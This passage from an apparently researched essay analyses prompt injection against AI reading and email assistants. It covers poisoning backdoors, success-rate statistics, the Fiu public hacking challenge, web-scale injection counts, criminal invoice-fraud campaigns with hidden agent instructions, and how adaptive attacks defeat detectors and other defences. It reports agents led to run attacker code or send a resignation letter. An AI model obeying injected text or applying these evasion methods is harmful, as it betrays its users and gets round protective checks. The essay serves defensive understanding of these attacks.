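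Outsiders may also break into the provider's systems. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not users' conversations or the models' weights, the numbers that determine how the models behave. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The case shows that customers' data can depend on the security of the provider's suppliers, including ones customers don't know about.

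### Backdoors planted in training

Someone can also tamper with a model before any reader uses it, by planting training examples that teach it a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which examines backdoors in AI agents, cites a finding that an attacker needs surprisingly few examples.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number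 of documents needed stays roughly constant, anyone who can get a few hundred pages into the training text might be able to plant a backdoor.

The backdoor in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant a subtler backdoor, such as a tendency to rank any article containing a certain phrase among the reader's 12, or that such a backdoor would survive the further training companies give their models. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. But a subtle backdoor would be hard to find, because the model would behave normally in any test without the trigger.

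An assistant that keeps learning from its user's mail might be easier to poison. Gwern's guardian angel would train continually on everything available about its user, including emails. This is supposed to make it resist prompt injection, since it would have learned whose interests it serves. But anyone who emails the user could also add to its training data, so its designers would need to decide which messages it should learn from.

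### What signatures and attestation can prove

A digital signature lets software check who issued a text and whether anyone has changed it since. Many mail servers already sign the messages they send, and Wu and colleagues describe proposals for model companies to sign their models' answers, which would let software detect changes made by a relay. But Time could validly sign both the page it shows people and the one it gives AI systems. Signatures on individual items also can't reveal that one is missing, although a gap in a newsletter's issue numbers would.

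Attestation can cover the whole assistant as well as a relay. Gwern proposes tamper-proof cloud servers that readers would reach over an encrypted connection. Readers would check the attestation to confirm what is running. If the fingerprint included the standing instructions, a change like the one xAI described would alter the fingerprint, and the reader's software could refuse to connect. Publishing Grok's instructions, as xAI promised to do, is a weaker safeguard on its own, because users still have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

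Attestation proves which software ran but doesn't prove that its output is true. An attested assistant may faithfully summarise a false article, and if a model already had a backdoor when its fingerprint was made, the fingerprint will still match. Someone also has to inspect the code. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in AEGIS, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten, but the part of AEGIS that handles the text is only 851 lines long. A full assistant would have far more code, and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights in the same way. Attestation also depends on the hardware maker, and Xie and colleagues did not try to defend against physical attacks on the chip.

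Running the model at home avoids relays and keeps the reader's requests away from the model company. Gwern nevertheless argues against it. Relatives and thieves can get at a computer in a house, home internet connections fail, and a house's electricity supply is limited. Most people also don't want to maintain a server, so a home assistant may end up running old software with known flaws.

The main objection to Gwern's alternative is that cloud servers are a shared target. An attacker could shut them down, leaving every customer without a filter, or take them over and turn the filters against their readers. Attestation would expose unauthorised software, but it can't keep the servers running, and a flaw in the approved code would affect everyone at once. Using several independent providers would limit the damage.

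Gwern's case is stronger for most people, who are more likely to neglect a server than to face an attack on a well-run cloud service. A journalist who expects a government to demand their data might reasonably choose the home computer. But wherever the model runs, it can receive a page that a site has altered for AI, and a model downloaded from the internet may contain a backdoor.

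## How often do attacks succeed, and how common are they?

Published success rates for attacks on AI assistants run from zero to nearly 100%, and rates for a single model can vary widely. One example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its system card, which describes the model and its test results, gives several rates for injection attacks. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed all 200 times. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on.

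The model was the same each time, but the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards differed, and a success rate means little unless all three are reported.

### What the percentage counts

Testers usually build a set of scenarios and attack each one many times. For example, an assistant might have to summarise ten emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a password. The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that worked. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so it can rise but not fall as testers make more attempts on the same scenarios.

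The share of attempts that succeed can differ greatly from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reported that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that figure counts attempts, each scenario had an average of 0.82 successful attacks. The share of scenarios with at least one success could then be anywhere from 0.41%, if every attempt worked in a few scenarios and none worked in the rest, to 82%, if no scenario had more than one success.

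The Opus 4.6 figures suggest that some cases are much easier to attack than others. About a fifth of the cases resisted all 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, 86% of cases would have failed within ten attempts and almost none would have lasted through 200. Persistence apparently helps an attacker mostly by finding the weaker cases. The test may also have been small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14.

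The rate that matters depends on the attacker. A spammer who sends one message to a million assistants cares about the rate per attempt, and even 0.41% would mean 4,100 successes. Someone who wants one particular reader's mail can try every day, so the rate per scenario matters more to that reader.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a model is with a fixed list of attacks. Scores are easy to compare because every model is tested on the same list, but a model with a perfect score can still fail against an attack that isn't on it. A list also becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already did so well on the commonly used tests that the tests could no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI therefore trained another model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks.

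A fixed test can miss attacks that often succeed, as a recent case shows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a setting called Auto Mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this setup against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

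Rehberger's attack contained no order to do anything harmful. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and Rehberger had arranged the site so that the assistant would take reasonable-looking steps that ended with it running the attacker's code. A test made up of hidden commands would probably not catch this. The 60% to 80% success rate is for one attack that an expert developed for one product. It shows that the product was vulnerable, but not how often attacks succeed in general or how often an ordinary attacker would find such a vulnerability.

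Google's newest models may be in a similar position. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if that description is right, the model would have resisted every attack on any other benchmark that included it.

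The choice of test can also change which model looks safest. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer restrictions. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark by an outside company, Gray Swan. However, it scored between two earlier Claude models on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests.

### The developers' own figures

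OpenAI tests indirect injections separately from direct ones, in which a user tries to override instructions that outrank their own, such as the developer's. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. Two sister models, Terra and Luna, failed against 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks.

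Two months later, OpenAI published new results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The table shows these scores as failure rates, alongside the Claude figures.

| Model | Date | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Direct | 0.01% |
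| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Direct | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Indirect | 3.77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive, in coding tasks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Adaptive, in coding tasks | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results in the table can't be compared, because the companies used different attackers and tasks. The trend within each company is encouraging. If OpenAI didn't change its indirect test between August and October, its failure rate on that test fell by about a quarter.

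The indirect rows are the relevant ones for a reading assistant, because an attack in a stranger's email is indirect. A rate of 2.87% means about one attack in 35 worked. Those attacks came from a model trained to find weaknesses, and most spammers have nothing as good. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red to fix its models as well as to test them, so an attacker with different methods might do better than GPT-Red did.

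Every model in the table is now at least one release old, and the newest models could do better or worse. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### Two thousand people against one mailbox

Most of these tests took place inside a company, with attackers the company chose. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the result of a public test. In 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email Fiu, a working email assistant, and try to make it reveal the contents of a file of secrets, for a prize. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model.

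Fiu's modest defences were a few lines of standing instructions never to act on an email by revealing the file or any passwords, changing its own files, running code or sending data elsewhere. Irarrázaval also told it not to reply to emails, because replying to all of them would have cost too much. It was still able to, so getting a reply was part of the challenge.

After the project reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, none of which extracted the secret. The senders impersonated administrators, invented emergencies and audits, and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes.

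Irarrázaval had expected injection to be much easier and ended up "considerably more optimistic", but still wouldn't trust an agent with unlimited permissions. The optimism seems fair, within limits. Thousands of attempts by motivated strangers are better evidence about everyday attacks than a company's list, and a mail assistant is similar to the software a reader would use. But several conditions made it easier for Fiu to resist attacks than it would be in ordinary use.

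The biggest limitation was that attackers who got no reply couldn't learn what nearly worked, so most of the attacks were not really adaptive. Irarrázaval considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, and would have let Fiu answer everyone if money had not been a constraint.

Fiu also had unusual hints that it was under attack. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that the volume of messages pointed to an organised security exercise. Some people had written only to congratulate it on its success on Hacker News, and Fiu told at least one of them that the praise might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets.

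The third problem came from processing emails in batches. When the first few in a batch were obvious injections, the model was more likely to treat the later ones as attacks too, which made some attacks look weaker than they were. Irarrázaval had to give each email a fresh context. An assistant that filters a user's reading in batches might drop a harmless newsletter because it followed three crude attacks.

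The test measured only whether a secret got out. It did not check whether Fiu could still summarise its mail accurately, or whether any email caused Fiu to rank it too high. These failures are subtler than revealing a file that the instructions mentioned by name.

The attacks on Fiu also caused harm that isn't included in the score. The flood of mail and the assistant's rapid requests set off Google's fraud detection, and Google suspended the account for three days. If a reader had relied on Fiu alone to get their mail, the attackers would have cut off their access without ever fooling the model. The emails also cost Irarrázaval more than $500 in model fees, or around eight cents each.

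### From no leaks to a yearly risk

Zero successes in 6,000 attempts doesn't show that the risk is zero, but it does put an upper limit on it. If every email had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 6,000 would fail is (1 − *p*)^6000. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.05%. At any higher rate, 6,000 straight failures would have been less than 5% likely, so 0.05% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt.

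Suppose the reader's assistant receives 10 hostile items a day, or 3,650 a year. At a success rate of 0.05%, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^3650, or about 84%. This is the risk at the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results, not a forecast, and the real rate could be far lower. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. The 0.001% column is illustrative, and the last column uses GPT-6 Sol's rate for indirect attacks.

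| Hostile items received | Chance of a success in a year at 0.001% per attempt | At 0.05% | At 2.87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0.05% | 2.6% | 78% |
| One a day | 0.4% | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten a day | 3.6% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

An assistant that seems very secure against a single malicious email can therefore still be at high risk over a year. If it receives ten hostile items a day, keeping the yearly risk of a successful attack below 1% would require a success rate below about 0.0003% per item. Showing that the rate is this low would take a test of more than a million attempts in which no attack succeeds.

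The calculation's assumptions don't hold very well, especially the assumption that attempts are independent. One person's 20 variations were probably closer to one attempt than to 20. If each of the 2,000 people counts as a single trial, the upper bound rises to 0.15% and the yearly figure to more than 99%. The same correction applies to the Claude Code test, where 720 clean runs give an upper bound of about 0.4%. Counting the ten runs of each scenario as one raises it to about 4%. Even that bound covers only attacks resembling the 72 in the test, and Rehberger's didn't resemble them.

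The calculation also holds only if future attackers resemble those in the test. A criminal could install the same assistant at home and practise until an attack works before sending it to the user, which would raise the success rate, perhaps enormously. But most criminals send the same message to everyone, and many would be less inventive than a crowd competing for a prize, which would lower the rate. The rate also depends on the model. Irarrázaval suspects that a smaller one would have done worse than Opus 4.6.

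Finally, both numbers have to describe the same kind of harm. Even a perfect estimate of how often attacks leak secrets would not give the chance of a false summary. The figure of ten hostile items a day is invented, and it affects the answer as much as the success rate does.

### How common injections are on the web

The best count so far covers web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web. It looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections in 1.2 billion pages, then excluded texts that only discuss such attacks, such as tutorials and news stories. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, from only 285 sites. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387, but those searches don't help to estimate a rate because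 they targeted the phrases directly.

Surprisingly, the sites' own operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% were in material that a site hosts for someone else, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. About 70% of the injections in the full collection were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.

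Many of the instructions seem to be aimed at AI companies more than at readers. Around 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and about 3,000 to detect AI visitors, while some 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. The most common type was a request for random numbers. A filter's user has more reason to worry about a site that claimed on 540 pages to be the authority on its subject and told models to trust no other source. Another site told assistants to send their users to a different address.

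Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received a page as plain text. Compliance dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, presumably because the structure gave the models clues about where the text came from. Converting items to plain text, as mail and feed software often does, may therefore make attacks somewhat easier.

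An assistant that processed 200 randomly chosen web pages a day would meet one of these injections about every 20 months, far less often than ten a day. The true rate is probably higher, since a search for known phrases misses attacks in unusual wording, and the data are more than a year old. People also don't choose pages at random, so the rate they encounter may differ. The average also doesn't apply to a user whom an attacker has targeted, because the attacker can simply send them an email.

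### Criminal campaigns by email

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Two security companies described email campaigns in October.

The first report came from Barracuda on 7 October. According to Mascellino, one email from the campaign looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge the sender's reputation. It tried to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment. If the recipient ignored it, the attackers had a second chance, because an assistant that obeyed the hidden text might describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task to change the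 account that received a supplier's payments. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the second campaign, a variation on invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails asked for about $88,000, supposedly owed to a cybersecurity company, and went mostly to financial controllers. They appeared to come from the founders or chief executives of the targeted firms, included invented earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. They also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent that processed them to forward them to the firm's accounts department, where staff who handle invoices every day might make the payment.

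Sublime tried the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting the message. None did what the fraudsters wanted, although the models may not have had permission to forward anything in the test. Trent considers this kind of attack still experimental and expects its scale to depend on how many organisations let agents act on their mail.

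Both campaigns show that criminals are trying these attacks. Neither account reports that an assistant at a targeted firm obeyed the hidden text, or that anyone lost money because of it. Most of the evidence on prevalence has the same gap. Khodayari and colleagues counted texts on pages, but tested obedience only in their own trials. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, but we can't tell from an average how many breaches there were. The clearest count of assistants obeying hidden text in ordinary use is still the 795 peer reviews at ICML, where the conference itself had planted a harmless instruction.

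Few victims have been confirmed. There may be few to find, but investigators can also easily overlook prompt injection. If an employee pays a false invoice because the assistant's morning summary marked it as urgent, investigators will find a fraudulent email and an employee who believed it. Unless they also examine the hidden text and the summary, they will probably record the case as ordinary phishing.

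## Can the model be trained, or screened, to ignore hostile instructions?

Developers try to stop hostile instructions by training the model to disregard instructions from strangers, having a separate program inspect the item or the model's response, or removing suspicious text before the model receives it. OpenAI and Anthropic combine training with screening in their products. Each method can make the reader miss legitimate mail.

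### Training the model

Training usually starts from a ranking of instruction sources, like the one in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, with outside text at the bottom. The trainers then give the model examples in which an email or web page contradicts the user's request, and reward it for keeping to the request. Anthropic, for instance, puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude when it recognises them and refuses to comply. The method's weakness is that the model learns only from attacks the trainers already have.

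Automated red-teaming is meant to supply new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its use on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards for success, to train a language model to write injections. The attacking model could test a draft on a simulated agent, then use a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it. OpenAI then trained the real agent on the attacks that still worked.

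One of those attacks was an email waiting in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI's attacker can read reasoning that the company hides from users, so it may find such weaknesses before outsiders do. But OpenAI published no figures on how much the new training helped or how often the retrained agent ignored something legitimate.

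*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including MetaSecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, MetaSecAlign completed 73%, compared with 57% for ordinary Llama. A fixed attack worked in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% for ordinary Llama. This suggests that such training need not make a model less useful, although a count of completed tasks might not show that a filter had begun to rank genuine requests too low.

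### Detectors

A detector is a separate, usually small model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers train it on ordinary text and known attacks. It gives each item a score, and if the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the item, warns the user or makes the main model more cautious. A detector can also check the main model's response before the software shows it or acts on it. Detectors are popular because developers can add them without changing the main model. OpenAI says it can also update its detectors quickly when a new attack appears.

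Anthropic scans all untrusted text that enters the model's context in its browser extension. It tested its defenses against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic did not report how often the detectors flagged harmless pages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came with more false alarms.

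Detectors work worst on attacks that look like normal business. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack that resembled a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and worked 50% of the time in testing. According to OpenAI, detectors don't usually catch such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A detector that has only the email can't check whether the meeting took place.

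### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and the software hides whatever the detector flags. If the user receives 200 items a day, nearly all of them harmless, the software hides about two legitimate items a day, or about 730 a year. The user misses each of those items, just as if an attacker had suppressed it.

The assistant shows only 12 of the 200 items, so the reader would never have seen most of the wrongly flagged ones anyway. If false alarms were random, the reader would lose one of the 12 about every eight days, but they probably aren't random. A detector trained to find instructions is more likely to flag the school's request for a form or the dentist's request for a reply than an article about gardening, and the reader often needs to see such requests most.

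False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If the reader receives one hostile item a week and the detector catches every one, it also flags about 14 harmless items that week. A reader who checked the blocked items would find 14 out of 15 legitimate, and would probably soon stop checking. Limiting false alarms to one a month would require a rate of about one in 6,000 harmless items (0.017%). With a second detector that has its own 1% error rate, the reader would lose almost four harmless items a day if the two make their mistakes independently.

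If a filter silently drops flagged items, a stranger's comment that looks like an attack could suppress a whole newsletter, just as one that provokes a refusal could. The filter could instead list flagged items by sender and subject line, as it could with refused items. Anthropic's software adjusts Claude's behaviour when a detector flags a page, which should lose less information than discarding the page.

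### Cleaning

Cleaning removes part of an item and passes on the rest. The simplest version uses ordinary code to delete text that a person viewing the page would not see. This should be quite effective against the injections now on the web, since Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of the injections in their study were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. But it leaves visible text in place, and Forcepoint has obtained false summaries without hiding anything.

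Deleting invisible text can also remove legitimate content. Web pages and newsletters often include written descriptions of their pictures for blind readers, which other people normally don't see. If a newsletter is one large image, that description may be the only text the model would receive.

A more ambitious cleaner removes visible text that looks like an instruction. A model has to judge which text to remove, so this kind of cleaner is a detector that deletes passages. Nasr and colleagues tested a detector from the company Protect AI that worked this way. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, it cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 30% of scenarios to 15%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%. The detector also misclassified some of the secrets that the simulated attackers were trying to steal as attacks and deleted them, so the researchers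 had to leave those cases out of its score.

The fall in completed tasks can be larger than the detector's false-alarm rate, because one wrongly deleted passage can ruin a task that depends on several. If each task needed five pieces of outside text and any false alarm made it fail, a false-alarm rate of about 12% per piece would explain the fall. At that rate, the detector would damage about 24 of the reader's 200 items a day. Five is an assumption, but the true rate would have to be far below 12% before anyone could use such a detector on their mail.

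Cleaning a message can also mislead the reader in a way that blocking it doesn't. If the cleaner deletes the sentence asking for the form by Friday, the assistant may summarise the school's letter as general news about a trip. The reader sees that the letter arrived and has no reason to open it. A visible mark wherever the software removed something would at least warn the reader to check the original.

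### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers were testing their defences with attacks that were too weak. Most developers used a fixed list of old attacks, or an automatic attack that they hadn't adjusted to the defence. In October 2025 the team published results from adaptive attacks on 12 defences, some built to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection.

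Three of the defences changed the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Another three, including MetaSecAlign, trained the model on known attacks, and four were detectors.

The remaining two relied on a check the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the item, and rejects the item if the model fails. MELON runs the task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON treats the outside text as an attack.

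The researchers tested most of the injection defences with an automatic search that generated a text, checked the result and revised the text to try to improve it, up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column counts only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Scenarios where a fixed attack worked | Scenarios where the search succeeded | Median attempts needed |
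|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against the search in most scenarios. The two defences that changed only the prompt barely reduced usefulness, but they gave almost no protection. PIGuard gave the most protection. It also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half, and when the search succeeded against it, it typically took only 46 attempts.

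The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 5% to 96%, and a different automatic attack got past Data Sentinel every time. The three remaining defences, two of which were designed to stop jailbreaks, failed at least 96% of the time.

The researchers also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automatic search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, the best single participant in 75%, and the participants together in all 29. People are therefore still worth including in a test, although hundreds of them attempted scenarios that the search attempted only once.

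These high percentages are shares of scenarios, and the success rates per attempt in the contest were far lower. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions to one challenge worked without a defence and 0.4% worked with MELON. MELON would therefore hinder a spammer much more than a persistent attacker. However, with one of OpenAI's GPT-5 settings, slightly more submissions worked with MELON than without it.

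The automatic search had advantages that a stranger emailing the reader would lack, such as seeing the detectors' confidence scores and being able to try again immediately. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but their results rule out treating any of the 12 defences as sufficient protection for an assistant with access to something valuable.

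The choice of main model also mattered. With no defence, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini and in all of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers expected that a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too. They left out designs that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

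### What has changed since

Nasr and colleagues concluded that training a model on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that training helps only if the attacker keeps improving during it. Two months later, OpenAI described training Atlas in roughly this way, and it has continued the approach with a later attacker, GPT-Red. Developers have also begun to report how the success rate of attacks rises with repeated attempts, which makes their figures more informative.

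Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has the best published results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios.

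This is much better than anything in the table above. But even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the failure rate on similar ones could be as high as 2.3%, and attackers may find scenarios unlike those tested. If 0.2% of attempts succeeded, one hostile item a day would give about an even chance of at least one success in a year.

Results for OpenAI's models on the same benchmark suggest that resistance to one attacker may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol did well against GPT-Red, but on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, only slightly below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in its outcome, but Nasr and colleagues would have predicted this pattern.

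Neither company has said that the problem is solved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. In March 2026 the company recommended designing systems to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. It added that a maximally intelligent model should resist manipulation better than a human employee, but that using one would not always be practical or affordable.

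When Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 results, it called injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. Anthropic's Boris Cherny sounded more confident about Opus 5, calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet" and very hard to attack successfully (quoted in Willison, 2026). Being harder to attack than earlier models doesn't show whether a complete solution is possible.

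Schneier goes further and writes that preventing prompt injection "is impossible in the general case". A commenter under the post objected that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might not mix trusted and untrusted text in one stream. The objection seems right. The failures so far give good reason to doubt that more training will make today's models completely secure, but they don't prove that a completely secure model is impossible.

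### Would a model of one person be harder to fool?

Gwern thinks models are vulnerable to hostile instructions because they are built as all-purpose assistants. A chatbot has to serve anyone, for any purpose, so almost any instruction would be reasonable from some user. Because it isn't tied to a particular user, a stranger's text can easily determine whom it serves. Gwern therefore thinks training against particular attacks only moves the weakness elsewhere.

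The guardian angel would instead emulate one person, learning from their mail and other writing to predict what they would say and choose. That person would find an instruction to send their passwords to a foreign address absurd, and the model would predict that reaction. It would treat the instruction as something it had read, as a person treats a phishing email. If it was unsure what its owner wanted, it would ask, and then train on the answer. Today's models don't learn from their mistakes in this way, so an attack that works once can work again until the developer updates the model.

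Gwern explicitly presents this as speculation. It is somewhat plausible, because information about the owner should help a model recognise requests that are wildly out of character. That information could also reduce false alarms, since a detector without it can't distinguish an expected request from a strange one.

Critics of the proposal accept that crude commands would fail, but expect new attacks to replace them. Because the model keeps learning about its owner, attackers could give it false information about the owner's preferences or how to interpret them. They also doubt that the assistant's personality is the underlying cause of the problem. They argue that any personality is a thin layer over a model whose basic tendency is to continue the text it is given, so some text will always make it misbehave.

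The critics' case seems stronger for a filter. Companies already train the helpful chatbot personality into their models' weights, and that hasn't protected it, so this kind of training is not enough by itself. Many harmful requests are also in character. A financial controller pays invoices every day, and a keen chess player might well want the chess club's notices at the top of the list. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with sellers, the assistant's information about the user made the seller's pitch more persuasive. A model with better information about its owner might make the pitch more persuasive still.

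According to research on role confusion, models tend to take text to be the user's if it sounds like the user. A model trained on one person's writing might therefore give special weight to text in that person's style, which an attacker could imitate from public posts. The training might equally make the model better at spotting imitations, and only an experiment could show which effect occurs.

Neither Gwern nor the critics offer experimental evidence on this question. Gwern plans to train a prototype of under 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text, but it is meant to test whether the model can write essays and answer questions as Gwern would, not whether it resists attacks.

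A fair test could give four versions of one open model the same simulated mailbox. The first would be an ordinary assistant, and the second would be the same assistant with a written profile of the owner in its context. The third would be trained on the owner's archive, and the fourth on an equally large archive of somebody else's writing. The fourth version is a control, because training on anyone's personal writing might weaken the chatbot personality. If the fourth version resisted attacks as well as the third, knowledge of the owner would not explain the resistance.

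The attacks would need to include requests that were absurd for this owner, requests that were in character, and false information about the owner's preferences. Attackers should have the same number of attempts against every version and be free to adapt. The experimenters would count successes per attempt and per scenario, legitimate items the model ignored, and questions it asked the owner, since a model that asked about all 200 items would be secure but useless. They would also let the personal model keep learning for several weeks to see whether a false preference faded or became permanent.

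If Gwern is right, the model trained on the owner's archive will do best even after the attackers adapt. The critics would expect its lead to shrink or vanish then, especially on in-character requests and false preferences. If the model led only on absurd requests, personal training would still stop some password thefts, but it would do little to keep a stranger's newsletter out of the reader's 12 items.

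## Can the system be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

Even if the model sometimes obeys a stranger, the developer can limit what the stranger gains. If the assistant has no way to send anything, an instruction to send out the user's passwords fails even when the model follows it. In this design, which security engineers call privilege separation, the component that reads untrusted text can't take consequential actions.

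### Three abilities that should not meet

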